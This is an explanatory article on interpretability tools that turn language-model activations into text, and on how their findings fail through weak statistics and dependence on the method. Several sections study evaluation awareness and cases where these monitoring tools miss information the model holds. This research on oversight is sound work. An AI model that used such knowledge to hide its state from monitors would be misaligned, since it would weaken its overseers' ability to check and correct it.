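# Why interpretability findings fail: weak statistical support and results that depend on the verbalization method

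## What are verbalization methods, and in what two ways do their findings fail?

Interpretability research tries to explain what happens inside a trained AI model. Most current work studies large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. Developers design the training process, but that process sets the billions of numbers that make up the model, and nobody can read those numbers directly. In recent years, researchers have started using language models to interpret them. A verbalization method is any procedure that produces natural-language statements, rather than a graph or a score, about a model's internal state or future behaviour.

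These sentences are already used in safety work. *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) describes how Anthropic, the developer of Claude, used one such method in audits of new models before release. On 26% of the problems in a popular coding benchmark, the method's output indicated that the model was aware it was being evaluated. A finding like this can fail because too little data supports it or because a different method would not have produced it.

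### Inside a language model

Text enters a language model as tokens, which are words or fragments of words. The tokens pass through layers, several dozen in a typical model, and the last layer yields a probability for every possible next token. For each token, each layer computes an activation, which is a list of numbers, usually a few thousand long.

Layers do not start a fresh list each time. As Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, explain, each layer adds its result to a running total, the residual stream. Leaving out some rescaling, the total after layer ℓ is

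h(ℓ) = h(ℓ−1) + A(ℓ) + M(ℓ)

where A(ℓ) is the output of the attention module, which brings in information from other tokens, and M(ℓ) is the output of a second module that works on each token separately. An activation at the last word of a prompt can therefore carry a good deal about the words before it, along with whatever the model has computed from them. Much of the trouble with verbalization starts here, because a correct sentence about an activation may describe the model's computation or merely the prompt.

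Older tools give less readable results. A probe is a small classifier that researchers train to predict one property from activations, such as whether the model is facing an evaluation or ordinary use (*Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, 2026). A sparse autoencoder is a network that rebuilds each activation from a few directions in a large dictionary. Researchers hope that each direction stands for one concept. A circuit is a set of model components and connections that together produce some behaviour.

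People also describe these objects in words. *Interpreting Language Models Through Concept Descriptions* (Feldhus and Kopf, 2025) surveys methods that show a language model the text snippets that most activate a neuron and ask it for a label. These labels can be poor. In the pioneering study, only 1,000 of 307,200 neurons got a description that scored at least 0.8 out of 1 at predicting when the neuron would fire. Verbalization methods generate text directly from one prompt, or from the activations it produces, without first cataloguing the model's parts.

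### Self-report

The simplest method is self-report, in which the target model (the model whose workings a study tries to explain) receives an ordinary prompt and a question about itself. In *Prediction, Explanation, or Over-interpretation?*, Bai asked models how likely it was that the current interaction was an evaluation, with five answers from "very unlikely" to "very likely", and counted either of the top two answers as a detection.

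The target model may answer with no special training, or researchers may first fine-tune it (train it further on a narrower set of examples) to predict its own behaviour. Bai fine-tuned a model to answer questions about a story it had not yet written, such as whether the lighthouse in it was old. The model then wrote the story, and any answer that didn't match it was an error. Answers about the model's present state can't be checked this way.

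A correct self-report also doesn't prove that the model consulted its own internals. Barez and colleagues collect mixed evidence. Models can sometimes name a concept that researchers have injected into their activations, without training for it, yet they predict their own sampling temperature (a setting that controls how random the output is) no better than they predict that of other models. In *Self-Reports Do Not Identify Self-Models*, Konrad held an intervention on the activations fixed and changed the example answers in the prompt. The reports moved toward the examples, so they were evidence only about how the model behaves in a given prompt.

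### Patching an activation into a prompt

A second route takes the activation out of its original context and lets a language model continue from it. Ghandeharioun, Caciularu and colleagues (2024), in *Patchscopes*, set out the general recipe:

1. Run the target model on a text and save the activation at one layer and one token.
2. Transform the saved activation if necessary, for example because the model that will receive it has a different size.
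3. Start a run on another prompt, which contains a placeholder token.
4. At a chosen layer, overwrite the placeholder's activation with the saved one, and let the run continue.

The other prompt might read "cat → cat; 135 → 135; hello → hello; ?", where the question mark is a placeholder. The pattern leads the model to repeat whatever is in that position, so its next token hints at what the activation contains. Applied layer by layer to the last token of "Alexander the Great", the method first produced Great Britain, then the Great Depression, and only later Alexander.

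*SelfIE* (Chen, Vondrick and Mao, 2024) uses a plainer prompt, a request to summarise a message, with the activation in place of the message. Neither method requires training, so both are easy to apply, but the model receives a kind of input it was not trained on. Barez and colleagues warn that this can distort the result.

An error here is text that does not come from the activation. Ghandeharioun and colleagues note that nothing else from the original prompt can leak in after the patch, but the remaining layers can add information of their own. Chen and colleagues give the example of an activation verbalized as "Mount Everest is a popular tourist attraction". The activation may have encoded that whole statement, or it may have encoded only the mountain and the model added a likely continuation. To help distinguish these cases, they score each word by its probability with the activation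 inserted minus its probability without it. A word that would have come next anyway scores near zero.

### Models trained to answer questions about activations

*LatentQA* (Pan, Chen and Steinhardt, 2024) addresses the problem of unfamiliar input by training a decoder model on activations paired with questions and answers. To get answers known to be correct, researchers give the target model an instruction, such as to act like a pirate, and save activations from the conversation. They then ask the decoder how the assistant behaves, and they know the correct answer because they wrote the instruction.

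Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, widened this diet to about one million examples. An activation oracle (AO) is usually a copy of the target model that receives three things: the number of the layer the activations come from, a row of placeholder tokens, and a question in plain language. At an early layer the method adds each saved activation v to the activation h of its placeholder:

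h′ = h + ‖h‖ · v / ‖v‖

The fraction scales v to length one, and multiplying by ‖h‖ gives it the length of the existing activation, so activations from different sources are added at the same strength. Training covers the questions about instructions, yes-or-no questions about a text (is the sentiment positive?), and a task in which the oracle predicts up to 20 tokens that came before or after the activations. The last task needs no human labels, so it can use any text.

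The oracles were then tested on models that were not used in their training. In one test, the researchers fine-tuned target models to give hints about a secret word without stating it. The oracle identified the word in 21% of cases, compared with 4% for the best earlier interpretability method. Errors are easy to spot in this test because the researchers chose the secret word.

In most real uses, nobody has planted anything in the target model. When Anthropic presented the method, it raised the resulting worry that an oracle might report its own inferences as the target's. For example, a target model might represent several facts about a user without combining them into the conclusion that the user is Irish. An oracle with practice in guessing demographics could draw that conclusion itself. Its answer would then misdescribe the target model, even though the user is Irish. On this view, an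 oracle errs whenever its statement about the target reflects its own inference, and checking the answer against the facts about the user will not catch the error.

The wording of the question is another source of error. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) trained its own oracles and found that simple rewordings shifted scores by as much as 10% either way. Given a query about bypassing electronic locks, one of these oracles produced a rationale about memorable brand names. As a precaution, *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) asked an oracle "evaluation or deployment?" with the options in both orders and averaged the results, since a model may favour whichever option comes last.

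### Natural language autoencoders

A natural language autoencoder (NLA) learns to describe activations without questions or an answer key. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues built it from two more copies of the target model, a describer and a rebuilder. The describer receives one activation and writes a text of under 500 tokens. The rebuilder receives only that text and must produce the original activation. The describer's reward is −‖h − ĥ‖², the negative squared distance between the original activation h and the rebuilt version ĥ, so the reward is higher when the two are closer.

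Training from a cold start fails because the describer has never seen an activation in that position and outputs nonsense. The researchers therefore began with imitation. They had another model, Claude Opus 4.5, summarize many text snippets, prompting it to describe what a language model "must be 'thinking about'" where the snippet ends. The describer learned to produce these summaries from activations, and the rebuilder learned the reverse. After that, training used the reward. *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) applies a small-scale version of the recipe to the open model Qwen3-8B. The describer writes eight candidate texts for each activation, and the reward determines which of them to encourage, over 500 rounds of training.

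Progress is measured by the fraction of variance explained, which is 0 if the rebuilder does no better than always producing the average activation and 1 if it produces a perfect copy. In the work of Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, this fraction typically reached 0.3 to 0.4 after the imitation stage and 0.6 to 0.8 in the finished NLAs.

That is a real achievement, but the reward doesn't measure whether the description is true, or even whether it is readable English. The describer keeps writing readable English because it was trained on the summaries and because a penalty discourages it from drifting away from its starting style. A false sentence doesn't lower the reward if the rebuilder can use it or ignore it. For example, given a passage on Korean historical records, an NLA produced the false claim that the passage cited a particular chronicle of the Joseon dynasty. Fraser-Taliente and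 colleagues found that claims about a passage's theme are more reliable than claims about its details, and that true claims tend to recur in the explanations of neighbouring tokens.

Those checks work by comparing an explanation with the passage, so they can't test a claim about the model's reasoning, such as that it regards the scenario as contrived. Anthropic therefore advises users to read explanations for their themes and to look for independent confirmation before fully trusting them.

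### Weak support and method dependence

In an invented example, one team runs a model on 40 prompts from a safety test and applies an NLA to the activations. The explanations mention a test for 12 of the prompts, so the team reports that the model "suspects a test" 30% of the time. A second team gives the same activations to an activation oracle, asks whether the model is under evaluation, and gets no positive answers.

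The 40 prompts are a sample of those that could have been used, and a different 40 could have given a count other than 12. A 95% confidence interval expresses this uncertainty. It is a range computed from the data by a method that, over repeated studies, produces ranges containing the true value 95% of the time. For 12 out of 40, the interval runs from about 18% to 45%, so the true rate could be well below or above the observed 30%.

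The interval also doesn't show that the flags have anything to do with tests, since the method might flag everyday prompts as well. Suppose the researchers check 40 everyday prompts and the method flags 6, or 15%. The effect size, which is the size of the difference being measured, is then 15 percentage points. The null hypothesis is that there is no real difference, meaning the method flags test prompts and everyday prompts at the same underlying rate. The p-value is the probability of a gap at least as large as the observed one if the null hypothesis holds. Here it is about 0.18 (by Fisher's exact test, a standard method for small counts), so chance alone would produce such a gap in nearly one study out of five. The confidence interval for the difference runs from roughly −3 to +33 points. The study therefore shows little either way about whether the model registers tests.

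This result has weak support, meaning that it can't be distinguished from chance with the data available. The strength of the support depends heavily on the comparison group. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues ran their NLA on 50 ordinary programming transcripts, it flagged 2, and both were conversations about designing evaluations. Compared with 2 in 50, the same 12 flags in 40 would have a p-value of about 0.001. If a paper reports "12 of 40" with no comparison group, readers can't tell whether the result is weakly or strongly supported.

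The oracle's result of 0 out of 40 is a separate problem. Its confidence interval runs from 0% to about 9%, well below the NLA's 18% to 45%, so bad luck with the sample does not explain the gap. A study with 4,000 prompts would probably just measure the same disagreement more precisely. This is method dependence, where a result appears with one verbalization method but not with another. The pattern is plausible, since Bai got clearly different rates of apparent evaluation awareness from self-report and from the two activation-based methods on the same small model.

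Several explanations would fit the hypothetical case. The NLA may be producing false mentions of tests because of patterns in its training summaries. The oracle may be failing to detect something that is present. Or both may work as designed but measure different things, with the NLA measuring what an open-ended description happens to mention and the oracle measuring how a model answers a specific question. Deciding between these explanations would require observing the target model's actual state, which nobody can do.

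Prompts from safety tests often look like safety tests, so an attentive reader could pick out the suspicious ones without any access to the model. A text-only baseline checks for this by having a reader, usually another language model, answer the same question from the visible text without the activations. If the baseline flags the same 12 prompts, the NLA's explanations may still be accurate, but the study gives no evidence that they reveal anything about the model's internals beyond what could be inferred from the prompts.

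Guarding against one failure does little to prevent the other. Even if a single-method study uses thousands of prompts and gets a tiny p-value, its finding can still be a quirk of the verbalizer, the model that turns activations into words. And a finding that three methods agree on still has weak statistical support if it was tested on only ten prompts.

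## Do different verbalization methods agree about the same model?

In June 2026, Bai and six co-authors applied self-report, an activation oracle and an NLA to the same small model, Qwen 2.5 7B. They tested whether each method could detect that the model recognised an evaluation, and whether it could predict features of a story before the model wrote it. They found that no method was consistent across the two tasks and none matched the others. Some of this disagreement is probably genuine, but some comes from how the team scored the methods, and the two are hard to separate.

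### Detecting evaluation awareness

The team took 200 samples from each of three benchmarks: one that tests for sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear), BIG-Bench Hard (difficult reasoning problems) and StrongREJECT (harmful requests that a model should refuse). For self-report and the oracle, the team used two multiple-choice questions. The first used the five-point likelihood scale. The second asked which description best fitted the interaction, and the team counted either "benchmarking or evaluation setup" or "research experiment studying model behavior" as a detection. For the NLA, a judge model assessed whether the explanations showed awareness of an evaluation.

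Self-report produced the most detections on all three benchmarks, while the oracle and the NLA each stayed under 5%. Bai reports no confidence intervals, but for a 5% rate, or 10 detections out of 200, the 95% interval is about 2.7% to 9%. If the two sets of answers were independent, a self-report rate of about 11% would be distinguishable from 5%. Sampling error is therefore not the main concern about the low rates on these benchmarks.

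The ranking of the methods is much less stable. In tests on two other models, released oracles detected awareness more often than self-report did on Qwen 3 8B, but less often on Gemma 2 9B. Anyone who tested only one of these models and assumed the same ranking held for the other would have been wrong.

More detections may also not mean better detection, although Bai reads them that way. Two of the five options counted as a detection on each question, so picking at random would score 40%. All three datasets consist of test prompts, with no ordinary conversations for comparison. A high rate could therefore come from recognising tests, from answering at random or from a habit of choosing "likely". An oracle that scores under 5% isn't guessing, because it consistently chooses the other answers, but it is unclear why it does so.

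### The placeholder artefact

Bai quotes an example of the oracle's written reasoning in which it leaned towards "likely" because "the structured format and specific layer mention suggest a controlled environment". This description fits the oracle's own prompt, which contains a layer number and a row of question marks where the activations go. That suggests the oracle was judging its own situation instead of the target model's.

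Bai suggests that the placeholder question marks may leak into the answer, because each one's activation is added to the target activation at equal strength. If the two activations point in unrelated directions, their sum has a cosine similarity of 1/√2, or about 0.71, with each of them, where 1 means the same direction. An NLA avoids this leak because it replaces the placeholder's embedding with the inserted activation, as Fraser-Taliente and colleagues describe.

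Leakage may not be the whole cause, since the layer number is also in the prompt as ordinary text. Either way, evaluation awareness is poorly suited to testing an oracle, because the oracle's own prompt looks like an experiment. Bai saw the problem only in an oracle that the team had trained on a narrow set of tasks, and not in released oracles, which had the broader training that Karvonen and colleagues recommend. The low oracle score on Qwen 2.5 7B is therefore partly a result of that narrow training, and is weaker evidence about activation oracles in general.

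### The NLA result that this one appears to contradict

A month earlier, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had reported that NLAs do detect evaluation awareness. They studied a much larger model, Claude Opus 4.6, on 16 evaluations. For each transcript, they picked 50 random tokens from the model's response, generated an explanation for each, and flagged the transcript if a grader found evaluation awareness in any of the 50 explanations. More than 5% of transcripts were flagged on 10 of the 16 evaluations. On 7 of those 10, the model never mentioned a test in its visible text.

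The researchers could not check these flags against the model's actual belief, so they tested whether the flag rate rose and fell as expected. Adding a vector that pushes the model towards evaluation awareness raised the rate on all six evaluations they tried, and subtracting it lowered the rate. Rewriting prompts to look more realistic gave equal or lower rates on all eleven evaluations, although several differences were within noise. This is reasonable evidence that the NLA's output responds to something related to awareness. The researchers recommend using the rate only to compare conditions, since a rate of 20% doesn't mean the model believes it is in a test 20% of the time.

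Flagging a transcript if any one of its 50 explanations is flagged can greatly raise the share of transcripts flagged. If each explanation had an independent 0.1% chance of being flagged, 4.9% of transcripts would be flagged, and at 1% per explanation, 39% would be. Explanations from the same transcript are not independent, so the real effect is smaller, but a rate under this rule still can't be compared with a rate from a single multiple-choice answer. Bai also lists activations from the prompt as the NLA's input, whereas the earlier study used tokens from the response.

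The two studies also compared the NLA with different things: Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used what the model mentioned unprompted, while Bai used what a model answers when asked. Bai names this as a likely reason for the different conclusion. Choosing between spontaneous mentions and answers to questions can reverse a result. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* cites tests by the UK AI Security Institute on Claude Opus 4.5 and its successor, Opus 4.6. When asked after an interaction, Opus 4.5 identified evaluations 12.5% of the time and Opus 4.6 did so 45.5% of the time, but spontaneous mentions fell from 11.0% to 2.3%.

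Fraser-Taliente and colleagues give a reason to distrust the higher number. A follow-up question lets the model reread the whole conversation and combine cues it hadn't combined while responding, so the answer may describe a conclusion that the question itself prompted. An NLA receives only one activation, so it has less opportunity to do this, but its open-ended description can leave out something the activation contains. The format of the question could therefore explain much of the gap between self-report and the NLA in Bai's comparison, but not the gap between self-report and the oracle, which answered the same questions.

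The definition of awareness also varies. The grader for Claude accepted "consistent with swebench task format", which refers to a known coding benchmark, but rejected "Indian chemistry exam format". In the *Model Organism* study, the unmodified model Qwen3.5-27B said it might be under evaluation on 1.5% of BIG-Bench Hard prompts, but remarked that the prompt looked like a test question on 44.5%. On StrongREJECT, the rates were 7.5% for suspicion of evaluation and 1.5% for remarks about test questions. Both are among Bai's three datasets, so a judge that accepts only one kind of remark could produce very different rates from one that accepts both.

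Finally, the NLA for the small model may be worse. Zhang and Turner, in *How robust are natural language autoencoders*, trained their own NLA on Qwen 2.5 7B and had a judge check its claims against the text. The judge rated only 7.6% of them plausible. For the Opus 4.6 NLA, the rates were 64% for claims about the theme, 28% for named entities and 24% for details. The judges and texts differed, so the rates are only roughly comparable, but the gap is large. Bai also mentions model size as a possible reason for the conflict. I would not read the low NLA score as a failed replication of the Claude result, because too much changed at once.

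### A comparison with a label for every prompt

Rates alone can't show which method is right. The *Model Organism* study addressed this by training Qwen3.5-27B to put a section sign (§) in its answer whenever it took a prompt for an evaluation, without discussing this in its reasoning. The researchers used the sign as a label for each prompt and tried to predict that label from activations recorded before the sign appeared, using an oracle, linear probes and the Jacobian lens, which translates an activation into scores for words.

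The measure of success is AUC, the probability that a method gives a higher score to a random prompt with the sign than to a random prompt without it. Guessing gives 0.5. The table shows only the best-performing version of each tool, which makes all three look better than they are.

| Prompts | Activation oracle | Linear probe | Jacobian lens |
|---|---|---|---|
| WildChat (real user conversations) | 0.562 | 0.794 | 0.821 |
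| BIG-Bench Hard | 0.716 | 0.850 | 0.777 |
| EvalAwareBench | 0.702 | 0.512 | 0.657 |
| Triggers | 0.517 | 0.527 | 0.516 |
| Median | 0.632 | 0.661 | 0.717 |

The oracle did worst on WildChat and best on EvalAwareBench, a benchmark built to study evaluation awareness. Its 95% intervals don't overlap with the probe's on either set, so this reversal is unlikely to be due to chance. On Triggers, another set of prompts for studying awareness, no method clearly beat guessing. The scores on BIG-Bench Hard deserve little weight, because the first word of the prompt ("Answer" or "Make") was enough to predict the sign with an AUC of 0.973.

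This is better evidence of method dependence than Bai's rates because it shows the methods making different errors against the same label. However, the label tracks cues that a prompt is a test question, not suspicions about the user's intent, so a tool that detected only those suspicions would score badly here.

### Predicting a story

Bai's other task, the questions about unwritten stories, avoids the problem of hidden beliefs. The target model always chose the most probable next token, so each prompt had one fixed story to check the answers against. Another model, GPT-5.4 mini, wrote questions about each story's length, character names and plot details. The team balanced the answers across stories so that no single answer would score well across all of them.

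Training slightly improved both self-report and the oracle. The two ended up close together on Qwen 2.5 7B and Gemma 2 9B, while trained self-report did best on Qwen 3 8B. Inserting activations apparently added little to what a model could predict by reading the prompt normally. Even an untrained model with activations inserted did better than Bai expected, so it is unclear how much of any oracle's performance comes from the activations and how much from its own general ability. *Do Natural Language Interpretability Methods Convey Privileged Information?* raises the same doubt about existing benchmarks, on which verbalization methods can succeed without access to the target model's internals.

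Self-report and the oracle could also disagree about many individual stories even when their scores were similar. Each got some questions right that the other got wrong, although training both on the task increased the overlap.

The NLA was not trained to make predictions, so the team looked for predictions in its explanations. They collected an explanation for every token of the prompt, had a judge extract claims about the coming story, and removed claims that only repeated the prompt. Of the remaining predictions, 60.8% matched the story. When they used only the explanations for the last two tokens, about 62% matched.

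That accuracy is hard to interpret without knowing how often a sensible guess would be right. A story about a lighthouse is likely to include a storm, for example. Scoring the same predictions against a different lighthouse story would give some idea of how much of the accuracy comes from such guesses. The text also doesn't give the number of predictions, so readers can't calculate a confidence interval. With 200 independent predictions, it would run from about 54% to 67%. Roughly two in five predictions were wrong, and the fluent text they came from gave no sign of which ones to doubt.

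The NLA's explanations contained no answer to over 95% of the benchmark questions. Leaving out an answer is a milder form of disagreement than contradicting one. The NLA was not asked, for example, whether the lighthouse was old, and reconstructing an activation may not require that detail.

The team also reversed the test by turning the NLA's predictions into questions for the other methods. Self-report answered 44.3% correctly before training and 47.7% after it, while the oracle answered 20.1% and 27.3%. Both did worse than on the original questions, which suggests that the NLA's explanations concern different aspects of the story. But the questions come from the NLA's own output, and the text gives no guessing rate for them, so the scores do not show that the NLA captures information the other methods miss.

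One creative task is a narrow basis for a general claim about prediction. A model may not settle on a character's name until it is about to write it, in which case no method could find the name in the prompt's activations. Bai acknowledges that some features may be harder to predict than others. A wrong answer about such a feature is weak evidence about whether a method accurately describes existing internal states.

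### Three explanations for the disagreement

Bai offers three explanations, which could all be true at once. They call for different evidence.

**The methods may disagree because they describe different parts of the same computation.** Self-report uses the model's whole pass over the text, the oracle uses activations from a middle layer, and the NLA describes one token's activation at a time. If this were the only reason, the descriptions from two methods should converge when both are given the same activation.

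Denamganaï (2026), in *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*, ran a version of this test on Gemma 3 12B. The released oracle and the released NLA described the same activations. A judge model then split each description into concepts and looked for them in the other description. It found that 71% of the oracle's concepts had no support in the NLA's text, and 84% of the NLA's concepts had none in the oracle's. Length explains part of this imbalance, since the oracle's answers averaged 4.1 concepts and the NLA's 12.4. The two methods' descriptions still overlapped clearly more than descriptions of different conversations did. In the first examples that Denamganaï inspected, the oracle described what the conversation was about and the NLA described the format and plan of the coming reply, so both could be correct.

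So reading from different places can't be the only cause of disagreement, but it does matter. When Denamganaï moved the oracle to another layer, its new answers overlapped with its old ones about as little as with the NLA's. The comparison is a little unfair to the oracle, which was given only the prompt "Describe this text." and read a layer it wasn't trained on. Methods whose answers differ in content can still agree on broader comparisons. *Distillation for Incrimination and Distillation for Capabilities* (2026) reports that oracles and NLAs both revealed planted quirks more readily in models trained with supervised fine-tuning than in models trained with KTO.

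**The methods may pick up different mechanisms behind the same behaviour.** Earlier work suggests that models do some tasks, such as arithmetic, with a collection of separate rules of thumb. An oracle might describe one rule and an NLA another. Researchers could test this by disabling the mechanism each description names and checking whether the behaviour changes, which comparing the texts can't show. If both interventions change the behaviour and their effects are separate, both descriptions identified real causes.

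Fraser-Taliente and colleagues ran half of such a test. When the first line of a couplet ended in "grab it", Claude Opus 4.6 tended to end the second with "rabbit", and the NLA's explanation mentioned a rabbit before the model wrote that line. The researchers edited the explanation to mention a mouse, converted both versions back into activations and added the difference to the model's own activation. With strong enough steering, "rabbit" disappeared and "mouse" and "house" became the most common endings, though the steering worked only about half the time. Bai's comparison includes no such interventions, so it can't show whether both explanations describe real mechanisms or one is merely plausible.

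**Some of the descriptions may have little connection to the computation.** Researchers can look for this when they know that an activation contains some information, by checking whether the description includes it. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) therefore measures whether a concept is decodable from the activation separately from whether the oracle's answer recovers it.

Denamganaï tested two verbalization methods, an NLA and an oracle, on multiple-choice questions with a hint pointing to one option. Gemma also answered the questions without the hint, which showed whether the hint had changed its answer. A linear probe on Gemma's activations distinguished the answers the hint had changed from those it hadn't, with an AUC of 0.87 on one set of questions and 0.76 on another. Yet none of the NLA's 630 explanations of activations at that point mentioned the hint. Automated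 readers then tried to decide from the NLA's text whether the hint had caused the answer. Their improvement over their score with mismatched text was at most 8% of the improvement needed for a perfect score. With the oracle's text, a language-model judge did slightly worse than with mismatched text.

This favours the view that verbalizations can miss information that is present. It also limits what agreement between methods can prove, because the oracle and the NLA both failed here. But the result covers only one position, just before the model answers. In the same experiment on Qwen 2.5 7B, the NLA's explanations at the hint's last token echoed the hint, whether or not the hint had changed the answer.

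## Where do a verbalizer's words come from?

An explanation that echoes a hint describes the prompt correctly but may contain nothing about what the target model did with the hint. Other correct-sounding descriptions have the same weakness. Suppose a researcher runs a model on a sentence about paella, passes the activations to a verbalizer and asks which country the dish comes from. If the verbalizer answers "Spain", the answer alone doesn't show where it came from. The target model may have retrieved that fact, and the verbalizer read it from the activations. The verbalizer could also have recovered only the word "paella" and supplied the country itself, or its training might have made it tend to answer "Spain" to questions about food.

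Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2026) tried to separate these possibilities in *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (listed by ICML as *Do Natural Language Interpretability Methods Convey Privileged Information?*). They call information privileged if an observer can get it from a model's internal states but not by prompting the model.

### The input text

Li and colleagues started with a benchmark from earlier work on verbalization. Each item pairs a short passage with a question about something the passage mentions. For example, one passage is a fragment about the reverse of the New Zealand fifty-cent coin, and the question is what the official currency is.

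Llama 3.1 8B was both the target and the verbalizer. Patchscopes inserted the activation of the passage's last token, while a decoder trained on LatentQA received the activations of every token. The text-only baseline was an ordinary copy of the same model that read the passage and the question. An answer counted as correct if the right word appeared within 20 tokens.

On Llama, the baseline and the decoder both averaged 0.64 over six kinds of question, and Patchscopes averaged 0.38. Despite the equal averages, the decoder beat the baseline on which sport an athlete plays (0.84 to 0.76) and lost to it on which country a food comes from (0.45 to 0.58). Both gaps were statistically significant. On a second model, Ministral 8B, the baseline averaged 0.68, the decoder 0.61 and Patchscopes 0.27.

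This is mainly a finding about the benchmark. The verbalizer's score of 0.64 doesn't indicate whether it read the target's knowledge. A reader without access to the activations did equally well. The target and the verbalizer are copies of one model and know the same facts, so the verbalizer would score about the same whether it read the target's answer or worked it out itself.

The second route requires the activations to contain the passage in a recoverable form. Li and colleagues tested this by training models to reproduce a passage from its activations at layer 15, using 8.8 million passages from a search dataset. With the activations of every token, the models reproduced the passage almost word for word, scoring 95 out of 100 on BLEU, a measure of overlap in wording. With a single activation, the best score was 13. These reconstructions kept the sentence structure but not the names, so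 "after moving into Pizza Hut Park in 2005" became "after moving to the Emirates Stadium in 2005". Both are football grounds, so the reconstruction would still give the right answer to a question about the sport.

An ordinary Llama then answered the benchmark questions from the reconstructed passages. This two-step procedure, text inversion, needs no interpretation of the activations beyond recovering the words. With the activations of every token, it averaged 0.64, the same as the decoder. With a single activation, it averaged about 0.3. Patchscopes averaged 0.38, but it tried every layer of the verbalizer and counted any success. Restricted to one layer, Patchscopes scored about 0.1. Li and colleagues write that inversion always does better under this restriction, but in their figures the decoder restricted to one layer still did better on the two questions about athletes.

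The experiment shows that the decoder could get its entire score by reconstructing the passage internally and then answering from it, though it doesn't prove that the decoder does this. A useful benchmark therefore needs questions whose answers can't be inferred from the passage.

The verbalizer's answer can also come from the researcher's question. When Li and colleagues asked about the New Zealand passage and added that the official currency "must be" the shekel, the decoder replied that it was "indeed the Shekel". When they suggested the forint more tentatively, it correctly answered the New Zealand dollar. Rewording the question without suggesting an answer also affected the score, which fell by as much as 60% with one paraphrase of the question about food.

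A verbalizer from another model family has different knowledge, so using one could show which model supplies the facts. Li and colleagues trained Ministral to read Llama's activations, but this mostly failed. The decoder's score on currencies fell from 0.79 to 0.00, and its output gave Japan as the origin of the paella in one passage. They acknowledge that their training may have been inadequate. They therefore kept the same model family and gave each copy different knowledge.

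### The verbalizer's own knowledge

PersonaQA is a set of invented people, each with a country of origin and a favourite food, drink, sport, music genre and board game. Li and colleagues used language models to help write 250 biographies and 250 interviews for each of 72 people, then fine-tuned the target on these texts. They then gave the target only the sentence "My name is" followed by the person's name, took the activations, and asked the verbalizer about the person. The name is the only relevant information in that sentence, so anything else in the answer must come from the target or the verbalizer.

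They made three versions:

- In the basic version, the details fit the name. Mohammad Aziz comes from Pakistan, eats biryani and likes cricket.
- In PersonaQA-Shuffled, the same names have details drawn at random. Mohammad Aziz now comes from France and likes skiing.
- In PersonaQA-Fantasy, names and details are both made up. Gravos Brixuna comes from Veloria and plays zephyrball.

A verbalizer that reads the target's new knowledge should do about equally well on all three. The table shows the share of countries that each method got right.

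| Method and model | Basic | Shuffled | Fantasy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text-only baseline, Llama | 0.36 | 0.02 | 0.00 |
| Patchscopes, Llama | 0.17 | 0.09 | 0.00 |
| LatentQA decoder, Llama | 0.72 | 0.03 | 0.00 |
| Text-only baseline, Ministral | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.00 |
| LatentQA decoder, Ministral | 1.00 | 0.01 | 0.00 |

The Ministral rows show that a text-only baseline is informative only if the reader makes a serious attempt at the question. On the basic version, the decoder got every country right and the text-only baseline almost none. This gap is not strong evidence of privileged information, because the baseline mostly refused to answer or hit the 20-token limit before answering, and the decoder's advantage disappeared once the countries no longer matched the names.

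Li and colleagues scored the same kind of decoder answers about the shuffled people against the original labels, which fit the names. The answers matched 94% of the original countries, although the target had learned different ones from hundreds of texts about each person. The decoder's answers therefore mostly reflected the country a name suggests. Oddly, they matched only 72% when the target had learned the countries that fit the names.

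The shuffled test alone doesn't establish their conclusion that the decoder relied on its own world knowledge. The target is a fine-tuned copy of a model that associated names like Mohammad Aziz with Pakistan before it saw any invented biography, and that association may well survive in its activations. A decoder that answers "Pakistan" could be reading the old association correctly while missing the new fact.

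#### Changing one model at a time

In a smaller experiment in the same paper, accuracy depended on the verbalizer's knowledge. Li and colleagues used Patchscopes on the first ten layers, with a prompt that listed other people and their details as examples. An ordinary Llama verbalizer got 1% to 3% of the shuffled details right, and it made almost no difference whether the target had learned them. When they kept the informed target and used a verbalizer that had also learned the details, accuracy rose to between 19% and 35%, depending on the layer.

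They also ran the test in reverse, with a verbalizer trained on facts that the target had not seen. They made a larger fantasy set of 200 people, with at most ten possible answers for each attribute, and fine-tuned the verbalizer on part of it. The target was either a model trained on all 200 people or an ordinary Llama trained on none of them. The last column gives the score of a linear probe trained on the first target's activations for 160 people and tested on the other 40.

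| Attribute | Decoder, informed target | Decoder, ignorant target | Patchscopes, informed target | Patchscopes, ignorant target | Probe, informed target |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Country | 0.20 | 0.12 | 0.18 | 0.24 | 0.18 |
| Food | 0.25 | 0.45 | 0.35 | 0.38 | 0.38 |
| Drink | 0.33 | 0.28 | 0.33 | 0.34 | 0.30 |
| Music | 0.23 | 0.23 | 0.47 | 0.42 | 0.20 |
| Sport | 0.15 | 0.26 | 0.34 | 0.35 | 0.25 |
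| Board game | 0.28 | 0.28 | 0.43 | 0.50 | 0.20 |
| Average | 0.24 | 0.27 | 0.35 | 0.37 | 0.25 |

Both methods scored slightly higher when the target lacked the knowledge being tested. If the answers had come from the target, they should have been wrong in that condition, apart from lucky guesses. This result is the paper's best evidence that a verbalizer's answers can contain knowledge the target doesn't have.

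#### How much of this is guessing?

However, some correct answers may be lucky guesses. With ten equally common answers, guessing scores 0.10, and if a fifth of the people share a favourite food, always naming that food scores 0.20. Fine-tuning on the fantasy texts taught the verbalizer which foods and sports exist in that world, so it could guess from the right list. Scores from small samples are also noisy. With 40 test cases and a 10% chance of guessing each one correctly, a verbalizer that only guessed would get at least seven right, a score of 0.18, about one time in ten.

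The informed-target scores are hardly better than informed guessing, so they give little support to Li and colleagues' reading that the verbalizer can describe the target once it shares the target's knowledge. The ignorant-target scores might be guesses as well. The verbalizer had learned 93% of the favourite foods in its own training data. If it had recognised the names in the activations and recalled what it knew about those people, it should have scored far above 0.45. On either reading, the target made little detectable contribution.

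Patchscopes needs an even larger discount because of its scoring. The verbalizer has 32 layers, the method tries an insertion at each, and one correct answer anywhere is enough. If each attempt had an independent 1% chance of success, the method would score

1 − 0.99³² ≈ 0.27

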